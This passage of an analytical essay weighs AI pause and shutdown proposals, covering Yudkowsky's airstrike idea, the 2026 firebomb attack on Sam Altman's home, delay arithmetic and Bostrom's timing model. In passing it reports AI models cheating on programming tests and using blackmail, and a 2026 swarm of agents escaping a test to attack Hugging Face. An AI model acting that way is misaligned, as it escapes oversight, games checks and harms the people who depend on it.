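The TIME essay does allow the Paris example, though the example sounds unfair. Yudkowsky wanted all large clusters closed, and a non-signatory state would trigger the threat by building one, whatever its purpose. In a note two days later, he described the target more narrowly, as a data centre "that might kill everyone on Earth". That is a far better rule, but enforcing it would require finding out what the chips were doing. A non-signatory might not admit inspectors, and intelligence can be wrong. One critic imagined a hostile AI fabricating evidence of a hidden cluster, much as false claims about weapons of mass destruction helped lead to the invasion of Iraq.

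Shapira replied that any serious law includes the possibility of force against people who break it. He compared the airstrike to a guard shooting someone who is about to plant a bomb in the Hoover Dam. But he was sympathetic to Alioto's objection in one case, agreeing that if only the US and China signed and then bombed data centres in France or Russia, people could call this "an internationally lawless thing to do". He wanted many more countries to join first.

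The case that troubled Shapira is plausible, because MIRI's draft treaty would begin with the US and China. He preferred to imagine a nearly unanimous vote at the United Nations, but Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's example, could veto any such decision in the Security Council.

### Bombing a country with nuclear weapons

The most serious objection is that the strike could cause a catastrophe. Vice argued that if the US or China bombed the other's data centres, the result would be war, "full stop". It reasoned that the Pentagon had recently shot down a Chinese balloon over American territory, so it was unlikely to tolerate an attack on San Antonio. It added that nuclear weapons already existed, whereas a superintelligence might never exist.

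Yudkowsky was asking governments to provoke a nuclear power over a danger they couldn't yet see. The US and China were an odd choice of enemies to illustrate this objection, because he wanted both in the agreement, but the objection applies just as well to Russia.

Another critic reversed the proposal by imagining that China gave the US six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, and threatened to bomb Silicon Valley if it refused. The critic put the chance of the US complying at under 1%, because giving in would invite another ultimatum. The critic thought the US would more likely hide its data centres and speed up its research in the hope that AI could defend it. China would then have to back down or bomb a nuclear power, and the danger from AI would have grown in the meantime.

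Yudkowsky's fullest reply is an example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He imagines North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. Diplomats would tell North Korea's leaders that their actions terrified the US and China, which would destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for its leaders. Even if some risk of one remained, he would still have the allies strike, because otherwise one country's threats would wreck the agreement that keeps everyone alive.

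This is an improvement on the original because diplomacy comes first. It is also a much easier case than Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads. Governments frightened enough to consider the strike could first cut off the target country's chips, trade and internet access. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out those steps, and listing them would have made the policy easier to defend.

### An example with invented numbers

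All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement has nearly finished a large cluster, and diplomacy and sanctions have failed. The world has 8 billion people, and a nuclear war would kill 4 billion of them. Three probabilities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the cluster leads to human extinction if nobody strikes.
- *s* is the chance that a strike prevents an extinction that would otherwise happen.
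- *n* is the chance that a strike starts a nuclear war.

If the allies do nothing, the expected number of deaths is 8*p* billion. If they strike, the country may rebuild or the aircraft may miss, so some risk of extinction remains, *q* = *p*(1 − *s*). The expected number of deaths is then 8*q* + 4*n*(1 − *q*) billion. The factor (1 − *q*) is there because a nuclear war adds no deaths if AI kills everyone anyway.

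| Extinction without a strike (*p*) | Strike prevents it (*s*) | Nuclear war (*n*) | Expected deaths, no strike | Expected deaths, strike | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 20% | 7.92 billion | 4.36 billion | Strike |
| 99% | 10% | 20% | 7.92 billion | 7.22 billion | Strike |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 0.80 billion | 1.16 billion | No strike |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 0.80 billion | 0.59 billion | Strike |
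| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.80 billion | 0.90 billion | No strike |

When doom is nearly certain, the other two numbers hardly affect the choice. In the top two rows, the strike would save lives on average even if it were certain to start a nuclear war, because almost everyone it endangers would have died anyway. TIME (2023) later reported that Yudkowsky had put humanity's chance of survival at 0% in April 2022, an estimate that makes the airstrike an easy decision.

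At a 10% risk of extinction, the choice depends on how likely the strike is to prevent extinction and how likely it is to lead to nuclear war, and no government could know either well. If the strike has an even chance of preventing extinction, it saves lives only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 10.5%. If it has a one in ten chance, the limit falls to about 2%. The 10% figure may also be too high, because someone who thinks AI in general has a 10% chance of killing everyone should probably give a much lower figure for a single data centre.

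Some would say that counting only people alive today understates the case for the strike, because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, whereas the survivors of a nuclear war could have children. If extinction counts as ten times worse than the deaths of everyone now living, the strike is the better choice in the third row as well. This disagreement about values would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities.

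The table also leaves out the purpose of the threat, which is to make the strike unnecessary. Suppose the threat has a 90% chance of making the country give up its cluster, and that this removes the danger. With the numbers in the third row, expected deaths fall from 0.80 billion to about 0.12 billion, so the threat is well worth making. But if the country refuses, bombing it would still be expected to kill more people than it saves. A rival who knows that the allies put the risk at 10% can work this out and call their bluff. Allies who believed that doom was nearly certain would prefer to strike, so their threat would be credible.

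This is why Yudkowsky thought it so important for governments to show how frightened they were. It also means his policy works best among people who already agree with him. Allies who are only moderately worried might make the threat, fail to convince anyone, and then have to choose between a humiliating retreat and a strike they don't want.

### After the attack on Sam Altman's house

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old from Texas with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard, according to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026). Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Police reported finding a document on him that discussed "our impending extinction".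 It also called for crimes against AI executives and investors, according to Henrys's *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*. He has not been convicted, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on 8 July that a judge had set a date for the preliminary hearing.

It wasn't the only attack that month. A few days earlier, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, somebody fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, passed on a report of a second attack on Altman's home that Sunday.

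FLI condemned the violence, as did PauseAI, a campaign group whose online forum the accused had joined about two years earlier. Newsmax reports that he had posted about 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence.

Some critics blamed the belief in extinction itself. Dossier asked what moral framework could limit people to op-eds and conference speeches if the threat was truly existential. Yudkowsky answered this kind of argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published after the attack. He wrote that a belief isn't false just because somebody might use it to excuse violence, and that this one gives no reason for violence anyway, because attacking individuals can't stop AI. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, the others would buy its share of the chips. He compared such attacks to parents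 killing puppies because they are certain their child has cancer, which wouldn't cure the child.

He also described a moral difference between lawful and unlawful force. In a well-run state, violence comes from a few known sources, and people can avoid it by following rules they can learn. Taxpayers know that if they pay, nobody will shoot them. A predictable law can still be terribly unjust, but people can at least avoid attack by obeying it. The victim of a firebomb at night has no such choice. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face the same law as everyone else and have no other violence to fear.

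Readers accepted most of this but disagreed with some of his reasons. One thought he had understated what local action can achieve, since closing a single leading laboratory might gain months for legislation or safety research. Another answered that political violence would still make it harder to build the coalition a treaty needs. That is a better argument than the one about puppies, because it can hold even if delays matter.

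Others were uneasy that he explained at length why terrorism wouldn't work instead of simply calling it wrong. According to one commenter, when people asked him whether terrorism would be justified if it did work, he denied having said it would be and linked to one of his old essays against letting ends justify means.

One reader asked what people should do "when the Law refuses to act". Another replied that private violence could never defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which would protect AI development if their governments wanted it, and that winning over a legislature was far easier. The question is fair, since Yudkowsky himself didn't expect governments to adopt his plan, but firebombs would be no more effective if governments refused.

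A commenter from Russia challenged the distinction, writing that some governments draft laws so broadly that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. Citizens there can't avoid the state's violence by obeying the law, so state force isn't always lawful in Yudkowsky's sense. Another commenter cited the English Civil War as a case where Parliament used force against a king who was breaking the country's own rules.

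The airstrike Yudkowsky proposed would meet his standard better than many real governments do. If the allies said exactly what would trigger an attack and how to prevent one, a country outside the treaty could predict the strike and avoid it by closing its cluster. But that country would have had no say in the rule, whereas even people who oppose a national law usually had a vote. The closest case in his own essay is that of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest or face the lord's soldiers. The peasant knows how to stay safe, but few people today would call the arrangement fair.

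## What could six months achieve, and what would an indefinite halt cost?

No AI laboratory announced a pause in the six months after the letter, though OpenAI may have come close to one unintentionally. When asked about the letter at an MIT event in April 2023, Sam Altman said that an earlier version had accused OpenAI of training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he added, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He also complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

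If "some time" lasted until late September, OpenAI did much of what FLI had asked, but nobody outside the company could check. Altman also hadn't ruled out training a model stronger than GPT-4 under a name other than GPT-5. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him saying that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

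In May, Altman signed the 22-word statement on the risk of extinction, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the statement dropped the "contentious pause business", so leaders of the three companies could warn the public about extinction without calling for a halt to their own work.

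Other companies sped up, with Meta and Amazon moving resources into AI. Gizmodo's *Everything that's happened in AI since open letter* (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reviewed developments on 21 September. The EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. But FLI also published a blunter assessment from Gary Marcus, who said, "No new laws have passed." Anthony Aguirre, by then FLI's executive director, complained that the AI companies acknowledged a possible need for a pause but wouldn't say when or how they might slow down. He wanted governments to be able to steer and halt AI development, and said that the steering wheel and brakes "don't even exist right now".

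### GPT-4's year in the lead

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for roughly a year after its release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

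The top score in the index stayed the same for twice as long as the pause FLI asked for, but laboratories kept training models during that time. The index covers released models, which are trained months earlier. OpenAI, for example, had held GPT-4 back for months after training it. Anthropic had to train and test Claude 3 Opus before releasing it, so it was working on the model that would overtake GPT-4 while the top score was unchanged. Other companies were training models too, and any model that was meant to beat GPT-4 but fell short would not appear in the record of top scorers.

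No lasting slowdown followed. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

GPT-4's long lead is still useful evidence about one of FLI's hopes, that a pause would "hold the moving target still" for policymakers. No released model overtook GPT-4 for about a year, and by Marcus's account the first half of that year produced no new laws. Policymakers couldn't have known in advance that the target would stay still, but with a promised pause they would have. Still, six months looks very short for legislation, even when no better model is released.

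### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold every year, a round number a little above the roughly fourfold growth for notable models. A pause of *d* years would then leave developers' largest runs smaller by a factor of 5^*d* than they would otherwise have been. For a six-month pause, that factor is the square root of 5, or about 2.2.

| Length of halt | Number of six-month pauses | Lost growth at 4 times a year | Lost growth at 5 times a year |
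|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 years | 8 | 256 | 625 |
| 30 years | 60 | 1 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^20 |

Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, sixty times as long as the six-month pause FLI's letter asked for.

The bottom row isn't a forecast, because nobody could pay for or power a training run 10^20 times larger than GPT-4's. Growth would slow long before then, with or without a halt.

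Even the top row is too simple, because a pause in training doesn't stop people from finding better algorithms. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. After the pause, a developer could use that improvement immediately. It could also use any chips it had bought during the pause, so it could soon make up much of the lost growth.

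Ability also differs from compute. Epoch's index of ability rose by about 4 points every six months before April 2024, and by 7 or 8 afterwards. A six-month pause would therefore have held back nearly twice as much progress if it had come a year or two later.

Finally, dividing thirty years into sixty pauses assumes that every six months of safety work achieves the same amount. With the roughly 100 full-time safety researchers that FLI estimated for 2023, thirty years of work is about 3,000 researcher-years. A larger field would probably need much less than thirty years, although 3,000 people couldn't finish in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Better models to study might also shorten the work.

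### What a short pause could show

The small size of the delay is an argument for the letter. If six months sets developers back by a factor of about two in compute, that's a modest sacrifice for finding out whether rival companies can keep an agreement and whether governments can verify compliance. The experience would also help people run another pause.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a pause agreed between governments. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and both close to building dangerous systems, neither country could safely stop alone. The two might still agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would require much less trust than a permanent ban, because a country that suspected cheating could resume training within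 months.

In a 2023 online debate about AI pauses, one defender wanted the world to have a "stop button" in case safety research fails, and didn't think anyone could build one later. FLI's pause would have been a first attempt at building one.

If OpenAI really had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, it could have agreed to the pause in April 2023 and barely changed its plans. Keeping to the pause would then have been little evidence of what it would do with a stronger model half trained and a competitor close behind.

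Bostrom also worries about pausing too early. People might see that nothing terrible had happened, decide that the pause was pointless and refuse to repeat it when it would do more good. Dario Amodei, who now hopes for "an extra year or two", also thought 2023 was too early.

Neither objection rules out an early pause. Governments will probably inspect data centres badly the first time they try, and it would be better for them to make those mistakes while the models are fairly harmless.

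### Overhang

During a pause, developers may keep collecting chips and ideas that they aren't allowed to use in large training runs. When the pause ends, they can use them all at once. People in the field call this build-up an overhang.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the same 2023 debate that an overhang could make a pause worse than useless. Most proposals, including FLI's, did not restrict chip design. She wrote that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, better hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI might improve very suddenly.

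She feared sudden improvement because it takes away the chance to learn. When each system is slightly stronger than the last, people can study its faults and use well-tested older systems to help check it. After a large jump, the new AI might be much smarter than its makers and all the AIs they trust. Yudkowsky shares this part of her reasoning, since he thinks most of the danger comes from having to get things right on the first try. They disagree about whether a halt makes that first try more dangerous or less.

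By Belrose's own figures, the overhang from a six-month pause is small. Chips would improve by about 15%. Companies might also stockpile chips, in which case the next model's increase in compute would be roughly twice that of a normal six months, making one larger step instead of two smaller ones. The world coped with GPT-4, which used about eight times as much compute as its nearest competitor, by the estimate FLI relied on.

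Over thirty years, the same doubling rate gives a factor of about 4,000, so Belrose's argument is much stronger against a long halt that ignores hardware. Governments could lift the halt gradually, but she doubted they would keep to an orderly schedule once the issue became a political fight. Yudkowsky's shutdown avoids much of this problem because it closes the large clusters, and MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict chip design and research on algorithms. Ending a thirty-year halt without these measures would be very dangerous, though they look excessive for a halt of six months.

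### Would rivals catch up?

Belrose didn't expect every important country to join a pause. A country that stayed out could gain a great deal of money and military power, and governments less worried about AI would have little reason to give that up. She expected the least careful researchers to move to companies in countries outside the pause, or to work for them remotely. Others might run illegal laboratories at home, using chips rented abroad. As the countries outside caught up, pressure to end the pause would grow, whatever the state of safety research.

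FLI had replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and in 2023 it was probably right. A competitor with an eighth of OpenAI's training compute would have needed about 1.3 years to close the gap if its compute grew fivefold a year. Six months of that growth would have cut the gap from a factor of 8 to about 3.6. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for a year, which fits this rough calculation fairly well.

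The same answer would be much weaker now. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. The lead typically changes hands every seven weeks, so a single company that stopped for six months would probably fall behind several others. A pause in 2026 would have to include all the leading developers from the start, or it would mostly change who was ahead.

### Does alignment research need stronger models?

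Belrose's other main objection was that a pause would hold back alignment research. Researchers would have to test their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, and she thought developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well. Users could still trick it into saying harmful things, but she considered that weakness separate from alignment, since a well-meaning human assistant can also be tricked.

She compared a pause to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and sometimes ran toy experiments. She thought this work achieved very little and left people with several misleading ideas. She noted that MIRI, which led much of it, has since said its efforts failed.

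This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who wants decades of careful work even though about two decades of it at his own institute produced poor results. He might answer that the field was tiny and that its failure shows how hard the problem is. Researchers during a halt would also have far more to work with than MIRI did in 2015, because they could keep studying every existing model. In 2023, hardly anyone understood what happened inside even the small ones.

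Later events supported Belrose's view that researchers needed stronger models more than they supported her optimism. Many of the problems that Jan Leike described at Anthropic, such as cheating on programming tests and blackmail, became obvious only in the more capable models of 2025. Researchers limited to GPT-4 might have missed them, or had no realistic examples to work on. But if GPT-4 was already about as aligned as it could be, as Belrose suggested, its more capable successors should have had fewer problems than they did.

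Her optimism came partly from what she called the white-box argument. A neural network is a computer program, so its developers can read and change every number in it. During training, an algorithm works out which way to change each number to improve the model's score, makes a small change, and repeats this many times. Nobody can do this to a human brain, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Belrose thought that if a model were secretly planning murder, training would almost certainly weaken that tendency, because plotting murder wouldn't help it earn good ratings.

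Yudkowsky calls the same numbers inscrutable. Both descriptions are true, because researchers can read a number without knowing what it does. Some readers of Belrose's argument objected that training rewards planning and acquiring knowledge, and that a very capable planner might decide to seek power as well. Others doubted that researchers could tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training. As long as they can't, training can reward good behaviour without anyone knowing what produced it.

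A six-month pause would hardly have affected alignment research, since researchers had barely begun to study GPT-4. During a thirty-year halt, the lack of stronger models could become their main obstacle.

### Halts that never end

Matthew Barnett, who also took part in the 2023 debate, was quite uncertain about a brief pause but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. He defined an indefinite pause as restrictions with no predictable end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose such restrictions.

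Barnett had examples of moratoriums that ended and of others that led to lasting bans. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the precedent FLI favored. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty ban in 1963, and bans on human cloning show no sign of ending. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. Barnett also thought that rules could amount to a ban without anyone passing one, as he believed had happened to new nuclear plants in the US.

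A halt on AI might be especially hard to lift. If the main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions, nobody can easily prove that a new system is safe, and Barnett doubted that developers could meet such a standard within decades. Overhang would add to the difficulty, because restarting would become more frightening with each extra year. Both problems apply to Yudkowsky's shutdown and to FLI's demand for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt."

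Bostrom adds that a pause could keep being extended even without new fears. Just as people who have decided to go swimming often hesitate at the edge of cold water, leaders who have agreed to restart AI development on a certain date might say "not today" when it arrives, and again on the next date. Competition normally prevents endless delay, but an effective worldwide agreement would remove that competition.

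Barnett worried most about enforcement. Using Joe Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, he estimated that developers should eventually be able to train a human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, the same level above which MIRI's draft would ban training. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, and better algorithms reduce the cost of training further. Even if an international ban made chips eleven times more expensive, he thought progress might cancel the increase within a decade.

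Governments would then have to watch ever more people. Barnett pointed out that they can't even get rid of tax havens, and the rewards for breaking an AI ban would be far greater. He concluded that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, though he admitted this was uncertain. He would accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think anybody had shown that it was.

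He also considered what people would lose by waiting. Advanced AI might make everyone far richer and help to cure diseases, including ageing. A halt that was too effective might stop anyone from ever building it. Yudkowsky doesn't want a permanent halt, but many people alive today would die before even a thirty-year halt ended.

### The people who would die waiting

Bostrom has tried to quantify the harm from an indefinite halt. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

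His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability *x* that it kills everyone instead, launching it gives people more expected years of life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

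This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year estimate. If superintelligence raised the expected 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long it's worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die before it happens. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for the longest expected life:

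| Yearly fall in the risk | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 0.1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 58 years |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The percentages on the left are relative, so at 10% a year a risk of 50% falls to 45% after one year. The waits are short when safety research works very quickly, because the work is soon finished, but they can also be short when it barely works, because waiting achieves little.

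In most of the table, the best wait is a few years or none, which counts against an indefinite halt. But the right-hand column is closest to Yudkowsky's view. Suppose the risk starts at 99% and thirty years of steady work would bring it down to 10%. Bostrom's formula then gives a wait of about 19 years, which is long but not indefinite.

It also ends with a 24% chance that everyone dies. Few people would call that safe, and Yudkowsky wouldn't. The risk comes out as acceptable because the calculation counts only the years that people alive today can expect to live.

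The formula also exaggerates how many people would die during a short wait. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years of life. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 62 million. Most people alive today are unlikely to die soon, so a more realistic death rate would favour longer waits.

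Bostrom tries several other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the thousand-year lifespans matter less and some waits become much longer. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, this discounting raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the best wait returns to zero. Because the results depend so heavily on the assumptions, a government would be unwise to use them to set a date.

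Bostrom's more detailed model is more useful for deciding when to pause. It assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have a system ready to launch, because they can test it and use it to help with the research. The easy gains run out after a year or so. In many cases, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

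This plan would put the pause much later than FLI wanted. It also works only if there is a stage when the AI is finished but can't yet do serious harm, and if leaders actually stop there. If Yudkowsky is right that a lab might pass the critical point without noticing, hurrying towards that point and then slowing down is extremely dangerous.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65, although Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people generally have more to gain from an early launch than younger ones. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that considering only existing people is "the correct stance". In 2003, he showed that very long delays that make extinction less likely can be worthwhile for someone who also counts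 all future generations.

### What supporters of a halt can answer

One supporter of pausing told Barnett that a global police state was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would almost certainly end the halt before they accepted one. That eases the worry about freedom, but it also means the halt would presumably collapse once it became intrusive enough. A thirty-year halt would require people to tolerate inspections for all thirty years, and the inspections would have to become stricter as training got cheaper.

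Another supporter questioned whether an indefinite halt had to be total, arguing that countries that ban nuclear tests still allow laboratory research on nuclear power. Governments could likewise permit particular kinds of AI once experts judged them safe. Barnett replied that a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all until the moratorium ends. MIRI's draft, which exempts uses such as medical technology, is closer to the supporter's version.

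Exceptions for medicine could make a long halt much less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years and launch it when the risk was very low. Most people alive today could then expect to live to see the launch. An AI trained only on biology might help achieve that slowdown. Yudkowsky considered a narrow exception for such AI but was willing to drop it. Keeping it could do much to answer the objection that his shutdown would leave people to die.

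## Where do other proposals fall between a pause and a shutdown?

FLI's letter and Yudkowsky's essay differ most obviously in how long the halt should last, but also in what has to stop, what would lift the halt and who would enforce it.

Later proposals mix features of a pause and a shutdown. The campaign group PauseAI wants a halt that ends only when developers can guarantee safety. In October 2025, FLI published a second statement, against superintelligence. In 2026, employees of the AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and Amodei called for slower progress without a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training that year.

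| Proposal | How long | What stops | What lifts it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's letter, March 2023 | At least six months | Training above GPT-4's level | A date or agreed safety protocols (FLI's documents differ) | Laboratories, or governments if they don't act |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Indefinitely | Large training runs and large clusters | Not stated | Allied governments, by airstrike if necessary |
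| PauseAI, from 2023 | Possibly forever | Training above GPT-4's level | A guarantee of safety, and democratic control | An international agency under a treaty |
| FLI's statement, October 2025 | No date | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No halt yet | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated, though the US would help build the tools |
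| Amodei, September and November 2026 | No general halt, but waits of 60 to 90 days | Use of a new model to build stronger ones, and training that fails a safety threshold | The end of the wait, or better safety | Companies at first, then the law |
| OpenAI's pause, summer 2026 | A little over two weeks | Training of one model | OpenAI's decision | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | The first stage of training for one model | Anthropic's decision | Anthropic |

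### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software firm, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Like FLI, the group wants nobody to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, but instead of six months, it wants the pause to last "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control".

PauseAI (2024) would ban a model as too powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the numbers that make up a model), if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, or if its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4. According to MIRI, training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so the compute limit would rule out training another GPT-4.

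PauseAI wants every UN member state to sign a treaty. An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve new training runs above a much lower size threshold, for which the group suggests a billion parameters. The group's proposed enforcement methods include chip tracking, energy monitoring and rewards for whistleblowers, but not airstrikes. It thinks individual countries, and California in particular, should start immediately, though it doesn't expect any of them to continue alone for long.

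PauseAI's conditions for lifting the halt are at least as strict as Yudkowsky's. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable and says that in that case nobody should ever train these systems, whereas Yudkowsky's essay implied that thirty years of work might be enough. PauseAI also says that even a safe superintelligence would need strong democratic control, because it would be too powerful for one company or country.

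A guarantee is a very high standard, and PauseAI doesn't apply it to everything. Belrose objects that alignment researchers need stronger models. On a page about how a pause could go wrong, PauseAI responds by proposing that some training runs could get approval. That would help researchers, but an agency that approved risky runs so that people could learn from them would be allowing those runs without a guarantee. PauseAI would also pause relevant hardware improvements to limit overhang.

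PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars, so it suggests limits on publishing better algorithms and making better chips, much like those in MIRI's draft agreement. It asks for less than Yudkowsky at the start, since it doesn't want to close the clusters, but the two proposals would become more alike as training got cheaper.

### FLI's second statement

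In October 2025, FLI called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted before there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably. FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

More than 32,000 people soon signed. Bengio, Russell and Steve Wozniak, who had signed the 2023 letter, signed this statement too, and Geoffrey Hinton joined them. So did people who rarely agree, including Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different statement, but he signed because he didn't want small differences to keep him from supporting this one.

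FLI's polling found that 64% agreed with its position and 5% supported the status quo. FLI was polling on its own demand, and few respondents can have thought much about how such a ban would work. But PauseAI cites similar American support for a pause, 64% to 69%, and Rodriguez (2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. The public seems to want slower AI development, but these figures don't show how much people would give up to get it.

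The 2025 statement has no time limit, and its condition for lifting the ban could keep it in place for as long as Yudkowsky's shutdown. If alignment took four years, the target OpenAI set itself in 2023, FLI's ban would last those four years plus however long it took scientists to agree and the public to accept their answer. If alignment took thirty years, the ban would last at least that long.

Yudkowsky's indefinite halt might end at about the same time as the ban proposed in FLI's 2025 statement. MIRI also sets a condition rather than a date, since it wants to delay superintelligence "for as long as necessary". On when to restart, the 2025 statement is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky's position than FLI's 2023 letter was.

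It is less clear what would have to stop, because FLI didn't say which training runs count as developing superintelligence. A supporter who thinks superintelligence is decades away could sign and expect no effect on today's companies for years. But Yudkowsky thinks a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing, so for him a ban on superintelligence means stopping large training runs well before anyone reaches it. One signatory with a similar worry wanted the ban to cover AGI too, arguing that somebody with a human-level AI could make it superhuman just by running it on more hardware.

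Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He thought a global body strong enough to stop superintelligence would itself be dangerous, and that people wouldn't enjoy signing any version that spelled out the details. Tegmark replied that campaigners could rightly demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That's fair for a campaign, but whether this proposal would stop anything depends on how superintelligence is defined.

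Ball said he would have kept quiet if FLI had asked for a permanent ban. He objected to the clause about lifting it because he couldn't see how research would continue in the meantime. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball had noticed a real difficulty. If a ban ends when superintelligence is safe, somebody has to do the research that makes it safe and somebody else has to judge the result, and FLI didn't say who would do either.

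Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The permanent ban is stricter than anything Yudkowsky asked for. But the pause could end as soon as the regulations existed, even if alignment was no closer to being solved, and an American law would not stop development in other countries.

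### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

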